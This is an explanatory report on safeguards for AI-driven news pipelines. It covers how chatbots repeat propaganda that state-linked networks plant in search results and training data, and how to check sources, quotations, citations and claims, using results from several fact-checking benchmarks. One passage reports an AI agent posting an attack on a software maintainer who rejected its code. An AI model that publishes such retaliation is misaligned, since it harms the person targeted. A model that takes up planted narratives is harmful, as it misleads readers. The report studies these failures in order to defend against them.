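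Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, ran their own test and concluded that chatbots cite these sites mainly where little else is available. They also argue that earlier work overstated the problem because it used too few questions. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, studied answers in three languages about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The results appear contradictory because the studies used different questions.

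| Study | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims that the network had spread | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, ten of them narrow | 5% of answers supported the claim and 8% cited a Pravda site |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% of answers repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
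| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions based on propaganda and on ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% of answers to the propaganda questions matched Kremlin narratives, and fewer of the others |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian |

GDI's 70% is the least comparable figure, because it includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers to these questions. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. Both overall rates are still far above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, which fits the idea that missing coverage makes the models vulnerable.

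Alyukov and colleagues' evidence for that idea is weaker than it looks. All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from the ten narrow questions. But the test had only 13 questions, so about 26 of the 34 would have come from those ten even if the subject had made no difference. Only three questions covered widely debunked claims, and the researchers asked all 13 on a single day in April 2025.

The Latvian study supports them on the Pravda network's small role, since Pravda sites accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations. Most of the rest led to openly Russian state media and institutions. But these sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where a lack of other pages can't explain the citations. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified such sources as state-affiliated.

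On balance, the network itself seems to influence chatbots mainly on topics where little else is written. This is still a risk for news publishers, because breaking news usually starts as a data void. In the first minutes after an event, there may be only one account of it online, and a pipeline that publishes within six minutes works under those conditions.

Planted material can also come from an organization with a respectable name. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a study by the British think tank Demos in which Mistral confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power plants. Its source was the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned propaganda organization founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. Of 3,000 answers from five models, 31% used the foundation's narratives without attribution.

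### What each defense costs

An allowlist, a fixed list of sites that the agents may use, is cheap to run, but the publisher misses stories because it excludes new sites, small local ones and founders who announce news on X. Somebody also has to keep it up to date. Space Daily, for example, would have been an obvious choice for a list of space news sites before its sale. A listed site can also publish something false. *The Economic Times* would have qualified as a major newspaper when it published the invented Jankowicz quotation.

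Blocking known bad sites loses fewer stories but achieves less. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 matched answers. The excluded sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but a false claim can easily appear on unlisted sites too.

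A blocklist also has no effect on text that a model was trained on, as DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out. A publisher can solve this by admitting no fact from a model's memory and treating a claim as unsourced unless the agent can produce a snapshot of a page or document.

Using only primary documents eliminates copying errors and most AI-written pages, but also much of the news, including anything a reporter learned by interviewing people. Primary sources can also be wrong, as the earthquake alert was. Coverage of company earnings and court rulings loses little under this restriction because the document contains the news, but a local dispute may have no documents to draw on.

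Tracing claims to their origin lets a publisher keep more stories, but it takes computing time. An article with 30 claims, each three pages away from its origin, could require 90 page visits, though many claims will share a path and software can follow several at once. Some of these searches will fail because of paywalls, deleted pages and uncredited copying. None of these studies measured how often an agent finds the true origin, so a publisher should test this on stories whose origins it already knows.

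Checking a page's age is the defense that takes the least work, since a program only has to compare dates. A publisher can lose fewer accurate but undated pages by having an agent look for the date in an archive or an official record before rejecting a page.

Waiting for a second independent source is the strongest of these defenses, but it also has the most serious drawbacks. If Merket's agents had waited for WIRED's report on the Black Hat talk, RuntimeWire would have lost its entire lead. An exclusive might never pass this test, because nobody else has the story.

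Waiting for a second source also helps only if the pipeline traces where that source got its information. A pipeline programmed to wait for any other outlet would have accepted Citybiz's AI-written version of RuntimeWire's own article as confirmation.

A sensible arrangement is to run age checks and tracing on every claim, and to use the allowlist only to decide how closely to examine a page. The publisher can then apply the wait only to claims that would do serious damage if false, such as an accusation against a named person or a report that a company is bankrupt. For the battery maker's 90% figure, it can skip the wait and attribute the number to the company.

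## Checking quotations and citations against their sources

A pipeline with good sources can still misreport them. For every quotation or citation in a draft, it needs to check whether the cited page exists, whether the page contains the quotation or supports the statement, and whether the named person really said the quoted words. An invented quotation attributed to Nina Jankowicz would have passed the first two checks, because it appeared word for word on a real page of *The Economic Times*.

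*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that AI agents cited real sources that didn't support their claims far more often than they invented sources. It tested the agents on unsolved questions in biomedicine and checked 4,863 of their citations. About 35 of these, or 0.7%, had an invented identifier, the number under which a database files a paper or clinical trial. Of the citations that led to a real record, 15.9% did not support the claim. A publisher that only tested whether links work would have missed nearly all the faulty citations.

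The 0.7% is an average over very different models. GLM-5.1 invented about 15% of its identifiers, mostly for clinical trials that it cited from its training. The margin of error for that 15% implies that GLM-5.1 supplied only about 157 of the citations but roughly two-thirds of the invented identifiers. The 15.9% may be somewhat too high, because the model that judged support read only titles and abstracts, and the support for a claim may appear only in the full text.

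### Keeping a copy of what the agent read

A source snapshot should contain the original file, the plain text extracted from it, the web address, the time of capture and a hash of the file. Every later check should use this copy, because the live page may have changed.

Snapshots can also prevent invented links, because the writing agent never has to type a web address. The software numbers each snapshot, the agent cites the number, and code turns the number into a link. *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule in a test of newswriting agents. An agent could add background to its draft only by inserting passages that an earlier search had returned, and anything else produced an error message.

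AI assistants that write their own links sometimes invent them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, catalogued such errors with the BBC in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). In one example, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". No such article exists, and the EU has no policy of that name. Trying to open the link would have raised doubts about both.

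A page that fails to open may be real but behind a paywall or closed to automated visitors. The pipeline then has no text to compare with the quotation, so it should hold the quotation until someone supplies a copy of the page. Software that skips the check when it can't open a page will skip it in the cases where a model is most likely to have made up the text.

For a quotation, the provenance record needs to include the quoted words, the speaker, the snapshot's hash, the position of the passage in the saved text and the result of the check. The position lets an editor go straight to the passage and lets the software repeat the check after every change to the article, including the headline.

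### Matching the words

A short program can then check quotations without using a language model:

1. It collects every passage in quotation marks from the draft, along with the speaker and the snapshot cited.
2. It normalizes the punctuation in both texts. Curly quotation marks become straight, different kinds of dash become one kind, and line breaks and double spaces become single spaces. It also ignores a capital letter at the start of the quotation.
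3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis or an insertion in square brackets, the program splits it there and looks for the pieces in the same order, close together.
4. It searches the snapshot for the result. If the words are missing, it blocks the article and returns the quotation to the writing agent with the closest passage it found.

Normalizing must never remove or replace words. A program that ignored short words to reduce false alarms could lose a "not".

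EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, includes an example about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, England. It compares a BBC article's quotation from Sharon Graham, head of the union Unite, with Perplexity's version. The table shows both and adds a correct draft.

| Text | Words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BBC article | "our members can’t afford to have savage pay cuts" | The source |
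| Correct draft | "Our members can't afford to have savage pay cuts" | Passes, because only the capital and the apostrophe differ |
| Perplexity | "Our members cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" | Fails at the 16th character |

Perplexity's version means almost the same as the original, so a model asked only whether the source supports the quotation might well approve it. But readers expect words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own, and the union leader's "savage" is stronger than "drastic".

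A quotation can also match its source exactly and still mislead. Suppose the battery maker's chief executive tells an interviewer, "The new cell is ready for cars, provided we can halve its cost." If a draft quotes only "The new cell is ready for cars", readers will think the cell is ready now, when the executive meant that it isn't yet. Code can flag any quotation that ends before the source's sentence does and show the reviewer the neighboring sentences. Journalists often shorten quotations, so most of these flags would be false alarms and should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic block.

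The missing context may also be about the speaker. In another of the EBU's examples, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits, without mentioning that this person was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

Figures need the same care. According to the EBU, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but ChatGPT left out that only 29 of the events had enough data to judge. Its answer implied a share of 11%, when the share among events with enough data was 86%.

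Matching a quotation's words to the source does not confirm who said them. ChatGPT credited Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal with the US "balanced and fair", but the source it cited correctly named the speaker as Yulia Svyrydenko, then his economy minister. Code could check that the speaker's name appears near the quotation in the snapshot. That would catch some of these errors, but an article about the minerals deal probably mentions Zelensky in many places, so a person or a model still has to read the passage.

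Very short quotations are also hard to check reliably, because a single word such as "stupid" could match almost anywhere in a long article. For translated quotations, the program has to match the original words, and a separate check has to compare the translation with them. For speech, the program can only match a transcript. If the transcript came from live captions, as at Black Hat, a reviewer should also listen to the recording.

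The safest method is to stop the writing agent from typing quotations. It would choose a passage by its position in the snapshot, and code would copy the words into the draft. The match would then only have to confirm that no later agent had changed them. Language models are not fully reliable at copying text. When Chien and colleagues built their collection of test articles, they used code to check that each extracted passage appeared verbatim in the original and discarded any article with more than five failures.

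### When the draft paraphrases

Exact matching doesn't work on a paraphrase. Code can still compare the paraphrase's numbers, names and dates with those in the source passage, but it cannot check whether the paraphrase connects them correctly.

Gemini, for example, wrote that Donald Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishing the two countries for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. The claim is false, even though the countries, the tariffs and the drug all appear in both texts.

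Chien and colleagues tried a looser comparison for rewritten text. Their software used a numerical score to find source passages similar in meaning to the finished article, and had the model rewrite the text if it found none. This can catch a sentence with no basis in the sources, but is much less likely to catch a reversal. "The minister confirmed the plan" and "the minister denied the plan" share a subject and most of their words, so such scores often rate them as close. A person or another model has to read the passage to decide whether it supports the paraphrase.

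### Invented quotations at *Ars Technica*

On February 13, 2026, the US technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent, and the account then posted an attack on him. The article attributed to his blog several sentences he had not written. In one, he supposedly warned that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

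In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh pointed out the false quotations. His blog blocks AI tools, so he suspected that a chatbot had failed to open the page and had produced plausible quotations instead. But Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters named on the article, said that he was ill and hurrying, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog as a direct quotation. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* adds that he had also been trying an experimental AI tool that was supposed to extract verbatim material.

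Checking for an exact match would have caught the quotations under either explanation, provided the software had a copy of the blog. If the blog had blocked the software, the rule about missing snapshots would have held the article until somebody saved the page by hand. A looser check, in which a model compares general meaning, might have missed the invented warning because it fits Shambaugh's subject so well.

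A snapshot would also have helped after publication, when a reader commenting on the blog wondered whether Shambaugh had edited his post after Ars Technica quoted it. With a saved copy, Ars Technica could have ruled that out immediately.

Ars Technica removed the article the same Friday. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to two days later, but that was when the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published an apology in its place. The site later dismissed Edwards, as Futurism first reported. Its policy had already banned AI-generated material unless the article clearly labeled it as a demonstration. Nothing in the accounts of the case suggests that the site checked articles for compliance, so enforcement depended on a sick reporter noticing his own mistake.

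### Quotations taken from AI summaries

Peter Vandermeersch had much more experience but repeatedly made a similar mistake. He had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish business of Mediahuis, a European newspaper publisher. In October 2025 he began a newsletter about journalism, in which he often called for human oversight of AI.

In March 2026 NRC reported that 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts contained quotations that did not appear in the articles and studies he cited. The Irish Times (2026) reported that there were dozens of these quotations, and that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had not made the statements there or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from his role as a fellow in journalism and society, according to Desmarais (2026) in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*.

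*Did I Really Say That?* (2026), an article in Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), describes a post about a CJR project on the future of journalism. The post quoted eight people as if they were part of the project, but none of them appeared in it. The article's author was one of the eight and searched at length for the remark attributed to the author. Google's AI Overviews suggested a speech by someone else that quoted the author on a different subject.

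In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch says he summarized reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's notebook tool and then worked from the summaries. He says he should have presented the words as paraphrases. The CJR author objected that there had been nothing to paraphrase.

NRC exposed these quotations by looking for the words in the cited publications, so an exact-match check against those publications would have caught them. The same check against his working notes could have passed them if the notes contained the same invented words. A pipeline's matching program must therefore check quotations against the snapshot itself, never against an earlier agent's summary of it.

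The seven denials were valuable evidence of fabrication, but a gate could have rejected the quotations without them. If the quoted words don't appear in the cited publication, the citation is wrong, even if the person said the same thing elsewhere. The writer can then find the correct source or remove the quotation.

### Linking every sentence to its evidence

Most sentences in a news article are not quotations, so a full provenance record also has to cover calculations and background facts. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) describes Data2Story, a system that tries to keep such a record. The system, built by researchers from Oxford, Stanford and the BBC, uses seven agents to turn a dataset into an interactive web article.

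The Detective searches the web for background and keeps the address of each source. The Analyst writes and runs code, and links each finding to the script that produced it. The Editor chooses among the findings and drafts the text, and the Designer makes the charts and images. The Programmer assembles the page without adding facts. The Auditor looks for overlapping elements and broken charts but does not check facts. Finally, the Inspector splits the page into sentences, charts and other elements, and links each one to its evidence, usually a line of code or a web address.

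Data2Story's article on the 2026 World Cup, for example, reported that about four in ten matches would be played at venues where the players' union FIFPRO saw an extremely high risk from heat. A reader can use a link to the code to see which matches the software counted, and a link to FIFPRO's assessment to check which venues the union flagged.

Lin and colleagues compared 18 Data2Story articles with human-written articles on the same data. The human articles came from The Economist, The Pudding (which publishes visual essays) and TidyTuesday (a community project that shares data sets). Each of 53 readers compared one pair without knowing which article was which. Data2Story's version won 39 comparisons and the human version won 13, with one tie. Data2Story's largest advantage was in transparency of data and methods, at 1.49 points on a seven-point scale.

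The Inspector helped 66% of the readers judge the articles, but 25% found it distracting, mainly because a single claim could be traced to several scripts, quotations and data sources at once. A publisher could show readers one main source and keep the rest for editors.

Next, Lin and colleagues had an OpenAI coding agent check each claim in the articles by rerunning the code behind calculations and opening the sources behind background facts. The agent could trace 93% of the claims in Data2Story's articles and 25% of those in the human articles.

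That comparison is weak evidence about the journalists, because the coding agent had the original data for every article but the Inspector's trail only for Data2Story's articles. For the human articles, it had to guess how the writer had reached each figure. A journalist's own notes and spreadsheets might have raised the 25% considerably.

Lin and colleagues stress that their figures, including the 93%, show whether a claim has "a verifiable provenance trail, not whether it is factually correct". If the Analyst's code treated missing values as zeros, the Inspector would link the resulting false average to the code that produced it. A reviewer who opened the link could still find the mistake.

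Some links are also weaker evidence than others. The Inspector linked 99.3% of the sentences it traced to the Editor's outline, and 74.1% to the Analyst's calculations. Another agent wrote the outline, so a link to it proves nothing unless the outline itself links to a source. A publisher should count a claim as traced only if its links end at a source outside the pipeline, or in code that runs on the original data.

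Even an outside source can be a poor one. In 14 of the 18 cases, Data2Story's article cited the human article that Lin and colleagues were comparing it with. On subjects taken from The Pudding, 44.3% of Data2Story's claims cited the human article, partly because that article also served as the data. Those claims could have a complete provenance record and still repeat the human writer's errors.

Visible links may make an article more convincing than it should be. When an AI judge scored the same articles with the Inspector open and closed, it rated the data's support for the claims 0.67 points higher with the Inspector open. Some of the increase may have been justified, since the judge could see the evidence. But people can also be impressed by references they never open. Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look like thorough research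 but do not support the claims.

### How accurate are AI citations?

Yle was describing answers it had reviewed for the EBU and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists assessed 2,709 answers. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. An answer with one bad quotation among five counted as faulty, so the share of bad quotations was probably lower.

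Of all answers, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as giving no source at all. The rate was 72% for Gemini and averaged about 18% for the other three assistants.

The broadcasters had a stake in the results, since many of the answers drew on their own reporting and they were pressing AI companies for more control over its use. The models are also long out of date, and they were already improving when tested. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, even though the earlier round had used paid versions of three of the assistants.

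Research agents search many pages and write long reports with citations, which is closer to what a news pipeline does. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 of these models, checking whether each link opened, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The models did worst on factual support, and also differed most on it.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that commercial models and research agents fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. It also summarizes a 2025 test, DRBench, in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search. A citation can fail in either way, so if 5% of links are fabricated and 94% of the rest support their claims, about 89% of all citations lead to a real page that supports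 the claim.

The fabrication rates are far above the 0.7% in *OpenBioRQ*. This may be because most of the biomedical agents copied identifiers from search results, while GLM-5.1 cited some trials from memory. If so, a pipeline that lets its agents cite only stored snapshots could remove most invented references, even with current models.

Unsupported claims would remain. If each of an article's 20 citations had a 94% chance of supporting its claim, and errors were independent, about 71% of such articles would contain at least one citation that didn't support its claim. *OpenBioRQ* measured a support rate of 84.1% for citations to real records, which would raise that share to 97%. All these rates describe what models wrote before any gate had checked it. None of the tests measured how many errors a gate like the one described here would let through, or how many genuine quotations it would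 block.

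## Checking whether a claim is true

Even an accurately quoted source can be wrong, so a gate also has to compare each claim with evidence from other sources. Language models now do most of this automated fact-checking. In a test on claims from early 2026, the best models judged about nine in ten correctly. But most claims in a news draft are true, so a checker with that accuracy would probably raise more false alarms than correct ones.

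### From one sentence to a verdict

Suppose a draft about the battery maker contains this sentence: "The company, which opened in 2015, said on Tuesday that its new cell keeps 90% of its capacity after 2,000 charges, more than any rival's." A fact-checking agent would process it in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "its" with the company's name.
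2. It selects the claims worth checking and leaves out opinions and predictions.
3. It retrieves evidence for each claim from the web, a database or the newsroom's archive.
4. It judges whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. It gives a verdict, or abstains if the evidence isn't good enough.

| Claim | Evidence the agent finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
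| The company opened in 2015 | Its entry in the company register | Supported |
| It announced the figure on Tuesday | The press release, with that date | Supported |
| The cell keeps 90% of its capacity after 2,000 charges | The release and articles that repeat it | Not enough evidence |
| No rival's cell keeps as much | A laboratory test in which a rival's cell kept 92% | Contradicted |

The pipeline could then keep the year and the date, make sure the text attributes the 90% figure to the company, and delete the comparison with rivals.

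Each step can go wrong. When the agent splits the sentence, the word "said" means it needs two claims, one that the company announced the figure and another that the figure is correct. If it checks only the announcement, it will approve the figure, which most readers will remember, without testing it. The sentence also leaves open whether the company or the writer is making the comparison with rivals.

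Splitting a draft into claims only checks what the draft contains. If the company tested the cell only at room temperature and the draft left that out, every remaining claim could still pass. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, describe a way to look for omissions. A model lists the facts in the reference sources and rates each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and importance to the subject. It then checks whether the text covers the highest-rated facts. They tested this on biographies and other long answers, but a news pipeline could do the same with its source snapshots.

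A model that selects the most newsworthy claims to check would probably skip a founding year. Human writers often get such dull details wrong, and software can check them easily, so a pipeline has little reason to check only some claims.

Retrieval often fails because the evidence uses different words from the claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a social media post that began "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast". The post shared no words with the relevant scientific abstract, and the software returned an unrelated abstract about sea temperatures.

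An agent can misjudge a claim because it stops searching too early. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a November 2020 claim by the US politician Morgan Griffith that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell 12%, from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, and an agent that found only these totals would call the claim supported. But carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, and the human annotators' verdict was "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking".

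Current systems are worst at abstaining. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system in the 2025 competition described by Akhtar and colleagues scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. This matters to newsrooms because "not enough evidence" is often the right verdict on news that is an hour old.

### Wrong verdicts despite the right evidence

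Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether fact-checking systems fail because they don't find the evidence or because they misuse it. They ran 293 claims through a system built on a small open-weight model, one that anyone can download. They first made searching easy by storing only passages that human annotators had picked out. A single search then found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence.

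The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it reached a verdict, but the system's safety rules overturned it.

One of the 293 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model read a sentence stating that the holiday honors those contributions, and it concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false. But it entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because this verdict had no supporting passage, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information".

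These rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65.0%, on one of the three collections of claims. A publisher might accept that loss of accuracy, because holding back a true claim usually does less harm than approving a false one. The system should at least record each verdict the rules overturn, so that an editor can see that the model had reached one.

When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small document stores with full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the software search again, or letting an agent choose its search tools, did not recover the loss. With the small stores, these methods had used two to nine times as many model calls, also without a consistent gain. A stronger model might use the extra searches better.

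The amount of text around the evidence matters too. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) hid the evidence for each claim inside filler text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and placed the evidence at eleven different positions. The five open-weight models they tested generally did best when the evidence came at the beginning or the end.

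The effect can be large. On one set of claims about Wikipedia facts, Llama 3.1 70B was right 62% of the time with no evidence and 82% with the evidence and no other text. When the evidence appeared about 70% of the way through 8,000 tokens of text, accuracy was 64%, so the evidence barely helped. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a newer and smaller model, varied much less, so this weakness may be disappearing. However, unrelated text, such as a passage about llamas, is easier to ignore than a real search result about the same company in a different year. An agent should therefore give the checker only a few relevant passages, with the strongest first, rather than whole pages.

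### How researchers score fact-checkers

AVeriTeC is a benchmark (a set of test items with known answers) made up of real claims that professional fact-checkers have already examined. The latest competition for text claims, in 2025, used 1,000 claims from 2024. For each claim, the organizers supplied the addresses of about 1,000 web pages that were available before the claim was made. Systems had to use open-weight models, run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim.

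The winning team, from the Czech Technical University, scored 33.17%. A correct verdict earned a point only if the system had also found enough of the evidence that the human annotators had used, so the score can be lower than the share of verdicts that were correct. The winner of the competition's successor, which covers claims that combine images and text, scored 54.55%, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026). The two scores come from different tasks, so the higher one is not evidence of progress.

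Speed would also be a problem for some publishers. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) reproduces a leaderboard in which the paper's own winning system took 54 seconds per claim. At that rate, a single machine would need 18 minutes to check an article with 20 claims, three times as long as RuntimeWire took to write and publish its Black Hat story.

Accuracy, the plain share of correct verdicts, can make a useless system look good. The correct verdict was "refuted" for 71.9% of the 2025 claims, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be 71.9% accurate. To expose this kind of failure, researchers use macro F1, which they calculate from two numbers for each label:

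- Precision is the share of the system's uses of the label that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the claims deserving the label that receive it.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, with each label counting equally. The program that always answers "refuted" has a precision of 0.719 and a recall of 1 for that label, which gives an F1 of 0.84. Its F1 is 0 for the other three labels, so its macro F1 is only 0.21.

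Usmanova and colleagues used both measures to test whether a system that does well on one benchmark also does well on others. They compared nine models and systems on four collections of claims. SANCTUARY, an entry in the 2025 competition, reached a macro F1 of 0.70 on expert-written biomedical claims, but only 0.31 on social media posts about climate.

On the climate posts, a simple statistical program scored 0.59 without looking at any evidence. It had learned which words tend to go with which verdict, so part of its score reflects a weakness in the benchmark. Two Llama models lost 19 and 24 points of accuracy on the same posts when given abstracts from a keyword search. When Usmanova and colleagues gave these models the passages that human annotators had chosen, accuracy was 14 to 22 points higher than with retrieved documents, depending on the model and the collection.

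The answer keys also contain mistakes. Two AI models examined 40 apparent errors, and both attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable answers in the key. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat differences of less than about five points as noise. A publisher choosing a checker would learn more from testing the candidates on a few hundred claims from its old stories than from a leaderboard.

### When someone has already checked the claim

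PolitiFact rates political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on predicting these ratings. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and October 2024.

The standard models had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3 when they answered from memory alone. Models that reason before answering did little better, and one did worse. DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate overall, but the results differed sharply by company. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Google's two models scored lower with search and almost never cited a page.

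DeVerna and colleagues then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. Macro F1 rose by an average of 233%, and the best score for any standard model was 0.90.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The correct summary was among the top six results for 98% of the claims, so a model only had to recognize which summary matched the claim and copy its rating. The experiment therefore can't establish DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that the models can work out the right label from good evidence and are limited mainly by their access to it. Summaries without the verdicts would have made a better test.

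Web search had a similar advantage. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o with search linked directly to the PolitiFact article about the claim.

Looking up old verdicts is still useful. Politicians repeat their favorite statistics for years, and a newsroom that stores every claim it has checked can catch the next repetition almost instantly. But the database has no verdict on a claim that nobody has checked. The closest match will be about something else, such as last year's unemployment figure, and a model that copies its verdict will give a wrong answer and cite a source for it. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news and warn that performance on it may be worse.

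### What the models of 2026 can do

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under conditions closer to news. It collects claims from professional fact-checking organizations and adds 1,000 every quarter, so that models cannot have seen the latest ones in training. Models searching the web may use only pages from before the claim appeared, which excludes the fact-check itself.

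The table gives results for claims from the first three months of 2026, many of which came with an image or video. A model had to score each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (sound). Accuracy is the share of scores that fell in the correct third of the scale. The error columns give the average squared distance from the reference score, so a complete reversal, such as +1 for a claim rated −1, counts as 4, and a score of 0 counts as about 1.

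| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Error on sound claims, with search | Error on false or misleading claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% | 1.36 | 0.33 |

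These results are much better than the older ones and are the best evidence that a model can check a claim before any fact-checker has published a verdict. No model reached an average error of 0.1, the level Rothermel and colleagues consider acceptable, but models released since then may.

The column for sound claims matters most for a news pipeline, because most claims in a draft are sound. Four of the five models made larger errors on sound claims than on false ones. Their tendency to rate claims as false does little harm to their scores on a benchmark where half the claims are false, but it would produce many false alarms in a newsroom. GPT-4o's error on sound claims was 1.36, so it would have done better on them by always answering "don't know".

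Fact-checkers rarely write about true claims, so Rothermel and colleagues had models produce most of their true claims by correcting false ones. They found no sign that models could recognize the corrected claims by their style. Still, a corrected rumor differs from an ordinary sentence about a company's earnings, which may be easier to verify.

Usmanova and colleagues obtained a very different result with Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the one in the table. It got 51 of 63 AVeriTeC claims right from the claim alone, 24 when given passages from a keyword search, and 55 when given the annotators' evidence. An agent version that could request a second search got 30 right.

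Search helped in one study and hurt in the other, probably because the searches differed so much in quality. Rothermel and colleagues' models had a web search tool, whereas Opus 4.8 received passages that a program had ranked by the words they shared with the claim. If those passages were irrelevant, "not enough evidence" was a reasonable answer to the question Opus 4.8 was given, although it counted as an error. Some of the 51 correct answers without evidence may also have come from memorized training data, since the AVeriTeC claims apparently date from August 2023 or earlier.

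A model's memory helps much less with recent events. When Rothermel and colleagues tested models without search, the models' average error rose from about 0.6 for claims from before the end of their training data to more than 0.8 for later ones. A model's score on old claims therefore overstates how well it will check current news.

### The first hours of a story

Suppose a post on X reports at 9:00 that a city's mayor has resigned. The model may label the claim false because its training data ended months ago, when the mayor was still in office. No fact-checker has written about the claim yet. A search finds the post and three articles that copied it, which together count as one source. At 9:40 the city publishes the resignation letter.

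The right verdict was "not enough evidence" at 9:00 and "supported" at 9:40. Benchmarks barely test whether a checker can wait for enough evidence before approving or rejecting a claim. Only 4.2% of the claims in the 2025 AVeriTeC test had "not enough evidence" as the correct verdict. The standard benchmarks also supply clean, complete evidence, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026). So there is no good measurement of how often a checker would wrongly approve or reject the post at 9:00.

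The correct verdict on a claim can change over time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) therefore introduces a Japanese benchmark that ties each answer to the date when the researchers retrieved the evidence. A pipeline should also store the time of each verdict and repeat the check while a story is developing. Otherwise, a death toll that was correct in the morning will still be labeled "supported" in the evening, after the count has changed.

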